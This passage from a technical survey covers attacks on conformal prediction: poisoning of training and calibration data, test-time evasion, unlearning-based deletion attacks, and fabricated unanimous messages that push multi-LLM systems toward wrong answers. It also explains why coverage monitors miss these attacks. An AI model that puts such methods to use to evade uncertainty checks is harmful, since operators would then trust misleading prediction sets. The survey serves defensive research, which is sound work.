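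Optimising the size of a prediction set directly is impractical because the size is a whole number. A tiny change to a training image usually has no effect on it, so the attacker can't tell which change to try next. Li and colleagues replace the size with a smooth penalty on how far the scores of the labels they want to add lie above the calibration scores. Retraining the network to evaluate every candidate would take too long, so they use gradients to estimate how the altered images will shift the weights, and choose images that shift them in a direction that helps the attack. Since the victim's network will not end up with exactly the predicted weights, they optimise for the nearby weights on which the attack works worst.

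They altered between 0.5% and 8% of the training images, by at most 16/255 per pixel, and trained eight new victim models for each experiment. The exact figures they give are for shrinking sets, which makes the model look more certain than it should:

- With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the targets' average set fell by 48% under the simple score, from 2.0 labels to just over one.
- Under RAPS, a variant of APS that favours small sets, it fell by 54%, from 2.84 labels to about 1.3.
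- With only 0.5% poisoned, the reduction under the simple score was still 38%.

Random noise in the same share of images (2%) reduced set sizes by less than 32%, so the optimisation clearly contributes, although some of the effect may not depend on it. The attack also outperformed noise at enlarging sets on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet collection, but those results appear only in a chart. On CIFAR-10, coverage stayed close to that of clean models.

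Existing defences helped only partly. With the smoothing method of Gendler and colleagues, which is meant for altered test inputs, the attack still shrank the targets' sets by 49%. With three defences against ordinary poisoning, it shrank them by between 24% and 49%, depending on the defence and the score. I would treat these results as early evidence because the images are small and the paper leaves its experiments on subgroup coverage, which matter a good deal here, to a longer version.

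Some of the same researchers later found an attack that needs no altered images. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that their data be deleted, and "machine unlearning" methods remove the influence of deleted examples without retraining the model from scratch. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which someone who has supplied ordinary data asks for a carefully chosen part of it to be deleted. On CIFAR-10, this raised a standard classifier's calibration error (the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) from 0.10 to 0.34, while random deletions left it at 0.10. Qian and colleagues also report, again in a chart, that the attack disrupts conformal sets for medical images. Whether the coverage guarantee survives depends on whether the operator recalibrates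 after the deletion. Recalibrating restores both premises, but keeping the old threshold means applying it to a different model.

The attacker can also be the model's owner. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers a lender that makes its model artificially uncertain about certain applicants and then declines to decide their cases, so that discrimination looks like caution. It proposes letting an auditor verify that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on a reference data set. A lender that manipulated its model this way before an honest calibration would satisfy both premises of the rank proof, although the paper does not study conformal sets.

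Scholten and Günnemann offer a provable defence against training-data poisoning. They split the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and base each label's score on how many classifiers vote for it. With 100 classifiers, three planted images can change at most three votes. However, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data is about 1,000 images, enough to reach all 100 parts. This kind of guarantee therefore covers much smaller attacks than the ones Li and colleagues tested.

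### Why a coverage monitor misses these attacks

An operator who later learns the true labels can check how often the prediction sets contained them. This is a sensible test for evasion, which can lower average coverage below 90%. But when an attack leaves both of the theorem's premises intact, the theorem still guarantees expected average coverage of at least 90%, so collecting more data doesn't help this check detect the attack.

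Suppose that poisoned training data make a model much worse on a subgroup with 5% of the cases, and coverage there falls to 50%. The calibration set contains the same subgroup, with the same high scores, and these push the threshold up. Coverage on the other 95% of cases rises to about 92.1%, and the average is

$$0.05 \times 50\% + 0.95 \times 92.1\% \approx 90\%.$$

In the previous section's example, an attack on the test inputs of 5% of cases lowered average coverage to 88%. Here, calibration brings average coverage back to its target, but it makes the prediction sets slightly larger for the cases that aren't attacked.

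Average set size is not much more informative when the attacker targets few cases. If 1% of cases go from two labels to ten, the overall average rises from 2.00 to 2.08. Checking coverage by subgroup works better if the operator checks the right subgroup. In a sample of 1,000 cases, the subgroup in the example would have about 50 members. About 25 of them would be covered instead of the expected 45, a gap far too large to be chance. An attack on a handful of particular images would escape this check too, since those images may never appear in a labelled sample.

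### Budgets and norm balls

Most guarantees against evasion assume that the altered input lies within a small distance $\delta$ of the clean one. This makes proofs easier because distance is symmetric. The clean input also lies within $\delta$ of the altered one, so a defender who sees only the altered input knows that the ball of radius $\delta$ around it contains the original. Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a calibration set in which an attacker may have moved up to $k$ examples, each within a ball. The clean calibration set must be among those the defender can reach by moving up to $k$ examples within balls of the same size.

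Real attackers often have no reason to stay inside such a ball. NIST's examples of attacks on vision systems include people who wear glasses in order to be misidentified. If each value in a 32-by-32 colour image runs from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.7. Turning a three-by-three patch from black to white moves it 5.2, although the patch covers less than 1% of the image. A ball with a radius of 2 would include the faint change to the whole image but exclude the patch.

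A threat model can limit the number of changes an attacker makes rather than the distance between the original and altered data. For binary data, Zargarbashi and colleagues limit how many zeros the attacker may change to ones and how many ones to zeros. Scholten and Günnemann count the examples that an attacker inserts, deletes or relabels. Editing an example's features counts as a deletion plus an insertion, however large the edit. This model suits an attacker who can contribute a few files to a data set and put anything in them.

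Neither kind of budget captures Hu and Su's attack as they set it up. The attack changes the conversation but not the question, so the distance between the clean and the attacked input is zero, and the attack fits inside every ball. A guarantee for that ball still fails, because it assumes that the score depends only on the question. The defender could treat the conversation as part of the input, but would then need a useful limit on which conversations an attacker can write, and a fluent, fabricated exchange between agreeing colleagues is not obviously far from a genuine one.

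Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model* that formal verification against every possible alteration includes attacks nobody could carry out, which makes the computation prohibitive and the prediction sets excessively large. They propose listing the known attacks, recalibrating the threshold to account for them, and adding new attacks as people discover them. This is a reasonable way to certify a product against specified threats, and it should give smaller sets. But the guarantee does not cover an attack missing from the list until the defender has found it and recalibrated.

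## Evasion: attacks at test time

Evasion happens after calibration, when the threshold is already fixed. In the earlier wolf example, a faint change to the photograph raised the score of "wolf" from 0.75 to 0.88, past the threshold of 0.85. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find such a change by computing whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel raises that score. The attacker then shifts all the pixels slightly in the directions that raise it, and repeats the process until the total change reaches the budget. If the probability of "dog" also rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the prediction set shrinks from {dog, wolf} to {dog}.

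The output shows no sign of the attack, and a user would normally take one label instead of two to mean greater certainty. Because probabilities add up to one, lowering the probability of "wolf" had to raise it elsewhere, and here the increase went to the label that was already most probable. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, because raising the score as far as the budget allows will put it above most thresholds.

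An attack can be detectable if it spreads the probability so evenly across the labels that none reaches the cut-off, leaving the prediction set empty.

### Measurements on images and network traffic

Gendler and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration, in a paper that also proposed a provable defence. They calibrated ordinary conformal prediction to 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, using VGG-19, a standard image network. With the same network and threshold, coverage was 90% on clean test images and about 30% on attacked ones.

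Coverage fell even lower in later experiments on CIFAR-10. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, attacked a deeper network, ResNet-110, and coverage dropped to nearly zero at very small perturbation sizes. It dropped more slowly when they scored many copies of each image with random noise added, instead of the image itself, even though they did not correct the threshold. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, saw some of the same benefit with a single noisy copy. Both papers plot the decline but do not tabulate it.

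More exact figures come from computer security. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, studied language models fine-tuned to read a description of a network connection and assign it one of five labels, such as "DoS" for a denial-of-service attack. Someone who sends malicious traffic controls some of the features in that description, including the number of packets sent and how long the connection lasts. Li calibrated on clean traffic with a 95% target, then shifted each controllable feature of the test cases by a random amount of up to 0.15 or 0.30 on a normalised scale. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B, averaged over three samples of 300 test cases:

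| Data set | Coverage, shifts up to 0.15 | Coverage, shifts up to 0.30 | Top answer correct, shifts up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39% | 36% | 32% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9% | 8% | 15% |

The shifts were random, not aimed at the true label. Two other language models and a conventional classifier built from decision trees showed the same pattern. The size of the damage partly reflects how disruptive the shifts were. On RT-IoT2022, the model's top answer was right less often than a random guess among five labels. Li also notes that an altered description may not correspond to traffic anyone could send, which makes this a stress test rather than a simulation of real attacks.

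On two of the data sets, the classifier's top answer was right more often than the prediction set contained the true label. The top answer has the lowest score, so it is left out only when the set is empty. At least 7% of the sets on HIKARI-2021 must therefore have been empty, and almost 6% on RT-IoT2022. An operator can see empty sets, but they also occur without an attack. For example, a classifier that is right 99% of the time can hit a 95% coverage target exactly only if the sets leave out some of its correct answers.

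Li then tested a deliberate attack on RT-IoT2022. For each test case, the attacker tried 20 changes of up to 0.15 and kept the one that gave the true label the highest score. The attacker needs the model's scores and the true label, but not the model's weights or the threshold. Coverage fell from close to 95% to between 0% and 0.6% for all three language models. For Qwen3-8B, the average prediction set held about 0.8 labels, so at least a fifth of the sets were empty and nearly all the others contained only wrong labels.

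Each of these figures is an upper limit on worst-case coverage, because a better attack with the same budget might do more damage. A lower limit requires a proof. Gendler and colleagues offered one, based on the calibration scores and the constant $M$ introduced earlier. But Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) found a mistake in it that resembles overfitting, which they describe in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. The proof uses the same calibration examples to set the threshold and to estimate how many scores lie safely below it.

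Massena and colleagues fix this with fresh examples. For each one, they compute a ceiling on the true label's score under any alteration within the budget. They then take the share of examples whose ceiling is at or below the threshold and subtract a margin for sampling error. If 78% of 5,000 fresh examples pass, coverage under attack is at least about 74%, at the 99.99% confidence level used in their experiments. The margin is this wide partly because the guarantee holds for every attack size at once. For most networks, though, the computed ceilings are too high for the audit to be useful.

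### Changing the conversation instead of the question

In all of these experiments, the attacker alters the input. In Hu and Su's study, the attacker instead adds fabricated messages in which other models all give the same wrong answer. Systems that combine several language models often let each model read the others' answers before giving its own, and the attack exploits a model's tendency to agree with a unanimous group.

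The main experiment used four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science problems, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Hu and Su set the threshold from the probabilities the models gave when answering alone, then asked the same questions with the messages added. They averaged the results over 2,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, and repeated the experiment three times with new messages.

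With a 90% target, coverage was 90.0% when the models answered alone and 73.9% when they read the unanimous wrong messages. Coverage rose to about 94% when the messages disagreed with each other or agreed on the correct answer. Giving one of the fictional speakers an impressive job title made almost no difference. In a broader test with six models and seven types of task, coverage under the attack was 69.8%.

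Raising the coverage target reduced the loss of coverage under attack. With a 95% target, coverage fell to about 86%, and with a 99% target it didn't fall. But at 99% the sets included nearly every option, so the attack could rarely exclude the correct one.

The models were often confidently wrong even without the attack, which made the threshold extremely lenient. With one threshold shared by all four models, the prediction set included any answer with a probability of at least 0.04%. Under the attack, the correct answer still fell below this threshold about a quarter of the time. The crossing counts given earlier (19.8% of cases out, 3.2% back in) come from one run of this experiment.

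### Which questions lose coverage

For the rest of their analysis, Hu and Su mostly averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the result as a single system. The attack cut this system's coverage from 90.1% to 75.7%, but the loss was very uneven. The table groups the questions by the probability that the system, working without messages, gave to the correct answer:

| Questions, from least to most confident in the correct answer | Coverage without messages | Coverage under attack |
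|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| 10–20% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| 20–40% | 100% | 70.7% |
| 40–70% | 100% | 84.3% |
| 70–100% | 100% | 97.3% |

The steepest fall in coverage, from 87% to 47%, came in the group just above the threshold, where the prediction set only narrowly included the correct answer. Impossibility results about conditional coverage don't explain this fall, since coverage in this group was close to 90% before the attack. The group makes up a tenth of the questions, so it accounts for only 4 of the 14 points by which average coverage fell. Most of the remaining loss came from questions that the system had always covered.

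Coverage of the lowest tenth went up. On these questions the system was already confident in a wrong answer, and the messages shifted probability away from it, some of it to the correct answer.

This grouping requires the answer key, but an attacker can choose questions without it. Attacking the tenth of the questions with the lowest reported confidence, as described earlier, cut their coverage from 92% to 52%. An attacker who could see only the prediction sets and picked the questions with the largest ones cut coverage by almost as much, 38 points. Attacking randomly chosen questions cut their coverage by 14 points.

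An operator would need enough labelled cases to notice the accompanying fall in overall coverage from 90% to 86%. With 999 calibration examples and 1,000 labelled test cases, a four-point drop is about three standard deviations and would look suspicious. With only 100 labelled test cases, the same drop would be well within normal variation. In Hu and Su's data, the combined system's clean coverage had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across splits.

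The results depend on the score. When Hu and Su used APS instead of the simple score, coverage just above the threshold hardly changed. But the APS sets contained almost all four options on average, so APS gives the same kind of protection as a 99% target.

### Differences between models

The four models differed widely in how far they gave way. To compare them fairly, Hu and Su gave each model its own threshold, set for 90% coverage on its own answers:

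| Model | Coverage under attack | Average fall in the correct answer's probability | How often the model switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 0.15 | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 0.23 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 0.38 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 0.75 | 76% |

The shared threshold was misleading. Under it, Llama appeared immune, with 99% coverage, while Qwen's coverage fell below 40%. The other three models assigned almost no probability to the correct answer on 12% to 21% of the questions, which pulled the shared threshold down to 0.04%. Llama's own threshold was 1.3%. The probability Llama assigned to correct answers had dropped substantially, but it rarely fell below the shared threshold.

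Even Gemma was not safe. Its average coverage stayed on target, but just above its threshold coverage fell from 87% to 71%.

A model's confidence when working alone did not predict how well it resisted the messages. Gemma and Qwen both gave correct answers an average probability of about 0.76 when working alone, but they reacted very differently to the messages. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, was more confident than any of the four, yet its coverage still fell to 63%. How often a model switched answers under pressure predicted its resistance better. Across six models, those that switched more often tended to have lower coverage under attack, with a rank correlation of −0.89 on the two main question sets and −0.71 on the broader range of tasks.

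That makes a switching test useful for choosing between models, though Hu and Su warn that six models from four families are too few to set a safe cut-off. All the models also date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in the strongest systems of 2026.

### Whether this is ordinary distribution shift

Hu and Su describe the attack as changing how the model scores an unchanged input. But the messages could also be considered part of the input, since the model reads them too. In that case, the attack changes which inputs arrive, while the correct answer to each question stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Their standard remedy is weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration example by how common that kind of input is at test time relative to calibration.

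If the input is only the question, weighting has no effect, because the questions are equally common before and after the attack. Every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. Hu and Su concede that weighting would apply in principle if the input included the messages, but they argue that the weights require a fixed distribution of messages at test time. No such distribution exists, because the attacker writes the messages and can change them after seeing the defender's estimate.

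This reply seems right for an attacker who adapts, but it doesn't address one who always sends the same kind of message. In that case, the objection has a different problem. Weighting can correct for inputs that were rare during calibration, but the calibration examples contain no messages at all, so none of them resembles an attacked case and no choice of weights can help.

Li tested weighting under much more favourable conditions. The random shifts came from a fixed distribution, and the weights came from a classifier trained to tell clean cases from shifted ones. With shifts of up to 0.15 and a 95% target, weighting raised coverage from 85% to 90% on HIKARI-2021, left it at 39% on CIC-IDS-2018, and raised it from 9% to 51% on RT-IoT2022. With shifts of up to 0.30, coverage also averaged 51%, but the three runs gave 16%, 73% and 64%. Li attributes this to a lack of overlap. When clean and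 shifted cases hardly resemble each other, a handful of calibration examples get nearly all the weight, and the threshold depends on which ones happen to be in the sample.

Weighting also assumes that the shift doesn't change how likely each label is for a given input. An attacker who makes malicious traffic look like harmless traffic violates this assumption too, because traffic with those harmless-looking features is now more likely to be malicious.

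The objection holds when there is no adversary. If the other models are honest but wrong at a steady rate, a defender can calibrate on recordings of their real conversations, and new conversations will be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

Hu and Su tested the equivalent for their attack by calibrating on answers given under pressure. Coverage returned to 90.0%, and in the group just above the old threshold it rose from 47.4% to 83.9%. The models were as easy to sway as before. Coverage recovered because the minimum probability for including an answer fell from 10.3% to 0.9%, which increased the average prediction set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

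They doubt that a defender could do this in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which questions the attacker will target, and a defender who knew that could just remove the messages. A defender could avoid the problem by calibrating every question under pressure, but this would produce larger prediction sets for questions that nobody attacks. The 90% coverage guarantee would also apply only to messages like those used for calibration, and the attacker can write different ones.

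## Poisoning of the calibration data

In the evasion attacks above, the threshold was right for clean cases, and the attacker pushed the true label's score past it. An attacker who can alter the calibration data can lower the threshold instead, which reduces coverage on unaltered test cases. Those with this kind of access include hired annotators, users whose feedback the operator reuses as labels, and organisations that pool their calibration data.

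### How far the threshold moves

With 999 calibration scores and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Suppose the attacker replaces the $k$ highest scores with very low ones. In sorted order, the $k$ planted scores now come first and the remaining clean scores follow, so the 900th score in the list is the $(900-k)$th clean score. The test score is still a clean draw, with a uniform rank among the original scores, and the expected coverage is therefore

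$$\frac{900-k}{1{,}000}.$$

Altering 50 scores reduces coverage to 85%, and altering 100 reduces it to 80%.

The planted scores don't have to be extreme, as long as they fall below the new threshold. For example, a classifier might give a calibration photograph of a fox a probability of 0.60 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox". The photograph's score is then 0.90, above the threshold of 0.85. If an annotator relabels it "dog", the score drops to 0.40. An attacker who controls labels can lower the threshold by changing them to match the model's mistakes, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. An attacker who controls the photographs can alter them so that the model recognises the fox, whereas adversarial examples are usually designed to cause errors.

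It matters a great deal which scores the attacker reaches. The same counting gives the expected coverage for other kinds of tampering:

| What the attacker does | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the highest scores with very low ones | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Deletes the examples with the highest scores | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Replaces randomly chosen scores with very low ones | 89.5% | 88.9% |
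| Adds examples with very low scores | 89.5% | 89.0% |

Nearly all the damage comes from removing high scores. Someone who can only add easy examples does little damage, because each addition also moves the threshold's position up by 0.9. But an operator who removes examples the model gets badly wrong from the calibration set, assuming they are labelling errors, does almost as much harm as the best attack in the table.

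Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, analyse the random case for numerical predictions. In their model, each calibration example has a probability $\delta$ of coming from some other distribution, which the attacker may choose freely. With a large calibration set, the threshold then lands somewhere between the clean percentiles

$$\frac{1-\alpha-\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\delta}.$$

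For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, these bounds are 89.5% and 94.7%, so coverage can fall by only half a percentage point but can rise by almost five. Zhang and colleagues also cite a simple correction from earlier work: run the method at an error rate of $\alpha(1-\delta)$. This is a small change, from 10% to 9.5% here, but it doesn't help against an attacker who picks the examples to replace.

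### Why useless sets arrive suddenly

An attacker who wants large prediction sets makes calibration scores very high instead, for example by relabelling clear photographs of dogs as cats. Suppose the threshold is the 900th smallest of 999 scores. If the attacker raises 99 scores above all the others, the threshold is the largest of the 900 genuine scores. If the attacker raises 100, only 899 genuine scores remain, so the threshold is an altered score that exceeds every ordinary score, and the prediction sets contain every label.

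Altering one score moves the threshold by at most one position among the clean scores, in either direction. There are 899 clean scores below the threshold, and coverage falls by 0.1 percentage points each time an attacker lowers the threshold past one of them. Only 99 lie above it, and once the attacker has raised the threshold past all of them, it can be any number. Statisticians call the share of altered data that makes this possible the breakdown point. For the 90th percentile it is 10%, which is why Zhang and colleagues require $\delta$ to be smaller than $\alpha$.

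The sets can become much larger before that point if high scores are rare. Zhang and colleagues show that random contamination moves the threshold by at most

$$\frac{\delta(1-\alpha)}{(1-\delta)\,r_0},$$

where $r_0$ is the lowest density of clean scores in the range the threshold could reach. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 0.05 if the density is 1 and about 0.5 if it is 0.1. Their prediction intervals extend by the threshold on both sides of the predicted value, so the length changes by twice as much. For a classifier that is often confidently wrong, on the other hand, the clean threshold may already be close to the maximum, as it was for the language models in Hu and Su's study. The last step then changes less.

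In federated conformal prediction, several organisations calibrate one threshold together and report only their scores, so these attacks don't require tampering with data. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) considers dishonest participants who report scores near zero, maximal scores, or their true scores plus random noise. The first two have very different effects when the dishonest participant is small. Suppose it holds 100 of the 999 examples and they are typical of the rest. Reporting zeros lowers coverage only to 88.9%, but reporting maximal scores makes every prediction set useless.

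### The most cautious threshold

Zargarbashi and colleagues protect coverage against an attacker who alters at most $k$ calibration examples. The attacker either moves the features of those examples within a ball, as described earlier, or replaces their labels with any others. The defender sees only the resulting calibration set $\tilde D$ and doesn't know whether any examples were altered, or which ones.

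The remedy is to consider every calibration set that could have turned into $\tilde D$ within this budget, and to use the highest threshold that any of them would give:

$$\hat q_{\text{cautious}} = \max_{D' \in B_k(\tilde D)} \hat q(D').$$

Here $B_k(\tilde D)$ contains all the sets that the defender can reach from $\tilde D$ by changing at most $k$ examples in the permitted way. The attacker's changes can be reversed, so $B_k(\tilde D)$ includes the clean set, and the cautious threshold is at least as high as the clean one. The cautious threshold therefore includes every label that the clean threshold would, so it gives at least the clean threshold's 90% coverage. The argument holds for each calibration set separately, so it doesn't matter how the attacker chose the examples or how much the attacker knew.

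If there is no limit on how far one altered example's score can move, the search gives the $(900+k)$th smallest observed score. For $k = 50$, the defender uses the 950th. After the attack that replaces the 50 highest scores, the 950th observed score is the clean 900th, and coverage returns to 90%. Without an attack, it is the clean 950th, so coverage is 95% and the prediction sets are larger.

The defender has to choose $k$ in advance and can't tell from the data whether it was large enough. Setting it slightly too low reduces coverage only a little. If the attacker alters 60 examples and the defender has allowed for 50, expected coverage is 89%. A larger $k$ raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger. At $k = 100$, the required score would be the 1,000th of 999, so the threshold would be infinite.

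The remedy also makes the opposite attack easier. If the defender uses the 950th score, an attacker needs only 50 arbitrarily high scores, instead of 100, to make every set useless. A limit on how far each score can move reduces this problem, but an attacker who can change labels faces hardly any limit, because almost every image has some label that the model considers very unlikely.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the label version on CIFAR-10 with a target of 90%:

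| Labels the attacker may change | Ordinary method, attacked | Cautious threshold, attacked | Cautious threshold, no attack | Average set size, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 1.62 |

Coverage returns to 90% under attack and is somewhat higher otherwise, which matches the counting argument. The losses are surprisingly large, though. The experiments generally used 100 to 150 calibration examples, and with 100 examples, changing one score should lower coverage by at most about one percentage point, not the two and a half observed. The calibration sets in this test may have been smaller. The table still shows that a small amount of tampering can noticeably reduce coverage when labelled data are scarce.

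For altered features, the defender also needs a limit on how far a small change to an image can move its score. Zargarbashi and colleagues obtain such limits by averaging scores over many noisy copies of each image (explained in a later section). When the attacker could alter three images, the average prediction set held about 1.8 of the ten labels. When the attacker could alter all of them, it held 3.2 labels if each image could move a distance of up to 0.12, and 7.3 if each could move up to 0.25. Even the larger distance is only about a seventh of how far an image moves when every pixel value changes by 8/255.

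The cautious threshold can be combined with defences against evasion, because those defences adjust the test score rather than the threshold. However, the threat model covers only attackers who edit calibration examples, not those who insert or delete them, which also changes the size of the calibration set.

### Majority votes

Scholten and Günnemann allow insertions and deletions, and try to protect each individual prediction set instead of average coverage. Their method divides the calibration data into separate parts, computes a threshold and a prediction set from each, and keeps the labels that enough of these sets contain. They assign each image to a part using the sum of its pixel values, so adding or deleting an image affects only one part.

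With a 90% target and 22 parts, the formula requires 18 votes. Suppose a label has all 22 votes and the attacker changes four labels in the calibration data. In the worst case, each change gives the attacker control of a different part's vote, and the label keeps 18 votes and stays in the set. With five changes it could drop out, so this arrangement tolerates at most four. A label with no votes enters the set only if the attacker controls 18 parts, so the guarantee against enlarged sets is stronger.

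The experiment used 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10. With up to four poisoned examples, over 93% of the prediction sets provably could not lose a label. With up to 15, over 87% could not gain one. Coverage on clean data was 90.2%. The sets held 0.94 labels on average, so at least 6% of them were empty. An empty set counts as safe from losing labels because it has none.

It isn't clear that voting improves on a single threshold here. Changing four labels out of 1,000 moves an ordinary threshold by at most four positions, and the true label's score falls in that gap in only about 0.4% of cases. Wrong labels can fall there too, but probably not many on data this easy, so ordinary conformal prediction may already leave more than 93% of its sets intact. Dividing the data makes more sense for training, where a single example can in principle influence the whole model. With 100 training parts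 and 40 calibration parts, Scholten and Günnemann could guarantee that just over 31% of the sets would not lose a label when the attacker could poison three training and three calibration examples. The sets held 3.4 labels on average.

The proof that voting preserves 90% coverage on clean data also has a gap. It treats the 22 votes on the true label as independent, but they all compare the same test score with different thresholds. If the image is hard, the label tends to lose most of the votes together. To get 18 votes, its score must be no higher than the fifth-lowest threshold, which is usually too low for 90% coverage. With 22 parts of 99 examples each, expected coverage is about 88%. The parts in the experiment had only about 45 examples each, and rounding raises the thresholds more at that size, which may be why measured coverage was on target.

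Zhang and colleagues describe EnCP, a voting method that another group published in 2026, as a similar defence against a bounded number of poisoned training or calibration examples.

### Random label errors

Most wrong labels are honest mistakes. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Romano, 2023) cites an analysis of ten widely used data sets that found 3.4% of labels wrong on average, and 6% in ImageNet. Errors on this scale usually raise coverage instead of lowering it, even if two malicious flips can break the guarantee.

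Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, studied noisy calibration labels using a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 images. They took the majority vote as the truth and calibrated on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority on about 5% of images. Coverage of the true labels rose from 90% to about 93%, and the prediction sets grew.

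The model usually assigns a low probability to a random wrong label, so the label's score is high. Random errors therefore resemble the attack that enlarges prediction sets. If 50 of the 999 examples, chosen at random, had scores above all the others, the threshold would be the 900th smallest of the 949 clean scores, and expected coverage would be 94.7%. Measured coverage is a little lower, presumably because people tend to confuse similar things, and the model also assigns those wrong labels a fairly high probability.

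Einbinder and colleagues give a condition under which such errors are harmless. Let $S$ be the score of an example with its true label, and $\tilde S$ its score with the recorded label, which may be wrong. Coverage of the true label is at least $1-\alpha$ if

$$P(\tilde S \le t) \le P(S \le t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

in other words, if the errors make low scores no more common. The proof takes two steps. Imagine that the test case also gets a recorded label from the same error-prone process. It is then exchangeable with the calibration examples, so its score is at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. By the condition, the score of the true label is at or below any given threshold at least as often.

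Deliberate label flips violate the condition because the attacker replaces high scores with low ones, which makes low scores more common. The proportion of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the danger. With 5% of labels wrong, coverage can be about 93% if the errors are an annotator's honest mistakes, but 85% if an attacker chose them to lower the threshold.

For classifiers, the condition holds if errors make each input's label distribution more even without changing which labels are more likely, provided the prediction sets contain the most likely labels. An annotator who labels a share $\varepsilon$ of the images at random makes errors of this kind. With $K$ possible labels, coverage then exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $\varepsilon(K-1)/K + 1/(n+1)$. For ten labels, 999 calibration examples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 4.6 percentage points.

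Honest errors can also violate the condition. In a simulation with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training and calibration labels. With random flips, coverage for an ideal classifier rose to about 94%, but when the errors relabelled the rarest classes as the most common one, coverage fell below 90%. This could happen in medicine, where an annotator who sees mostly healthy scans may miss the few abnormal ones. For numerical predictions, coverage fell when the errors pulled the recorded values towards their average, because this made the data look more predictable than they were.

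Einbinder and colleagues prove that whenever errors change the overall distribution of labels, some score function gives lower coverage with the noisy labels than with clean ones. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) makes no assumption about the errors and concludes that coverage can be too high or too low, depending on the sign of one quantity evaluated at the threshold. Estimating that quantity requires some knowledge of how the errors arise.

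An operator may not notice either problem. If the labels used to check coverage come from the same error-prone source as the calibration labels, the measured coverage will be close to 90% whatever the true coverage is. Methods that keep adjusting the threshold after deployment continuously depend on such labels. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds that random label errors push these methods' miss rate away from the target, and that the gap grows with the error rate. The paper's modified update rule removes the gap if the errors are uniform and their rate is known. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies a harsher case, in which noise or an attacker can reverse any report of whether the last prediction set contained the true label.

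Contamination has a similar effect when conformal methods look for outliers, such as fraudulent payments. The reference set should contain only normal cases, but a few outliers often slip in. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proves that, in realistic cases without an adversary, this makes the method overcautious. It keeps false alarms within the guaranteed limit but misses more outliers, which would help a fraudster who can plant examples in the reference set. The paper proposes checking a limited number of the cases that look most like outliers and removing those that are. In experiments, this improved detection and kept false alarms within the limit. Deleting every suspicious case without checking would also remove normal cases with high scores and lower the threshold too far.

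## Attackers who know the procedure, and calibration on attacked data

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key, because the owner can replace a leaked key but not a leaked design. The operator of a conformal system might try to hide the model with its score function, the threshold, the calibration set, or any random numbers the method draws. Hiding some of these protects the system much more than hiding others.

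### What each secret is worth

An attacker who knows only that an operator uses conformal prediction can infer that the threshold was set before the test case arrived, and that the guarantee is an average, so it is worth looking for hard cases. The attacker can also practise on a similar model, which worked almost as well as access to the real system in Hu and Su's experiment.

Most of the rest of the attacker's advantage comes from knowing the score function, including the model behind it. An attacker who has it can search for the permitted alteration that gives the true label the highest score. If that score isn't above the threshold, no permitted alteration can exclude the label from the prediction set. An attacker who only wants to exclude the true label therefore gains nothing from knowing the threshold.

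Enlarging the prediction set is harder to do without knowing the threshold. One alteration might bring three labels just under a score of 0.85 while another brings five just under 0.95, and which adds more labels to the set depends on the threshold. OPSA, the attack on set size by Bao and colleagues, avoids this problem because it compares every label with the true label instead of the threshold, as described earlier. But it requires the model's gradients (how its outputs respond to each pixel), so the attacker needs the weights or a good copy of them.

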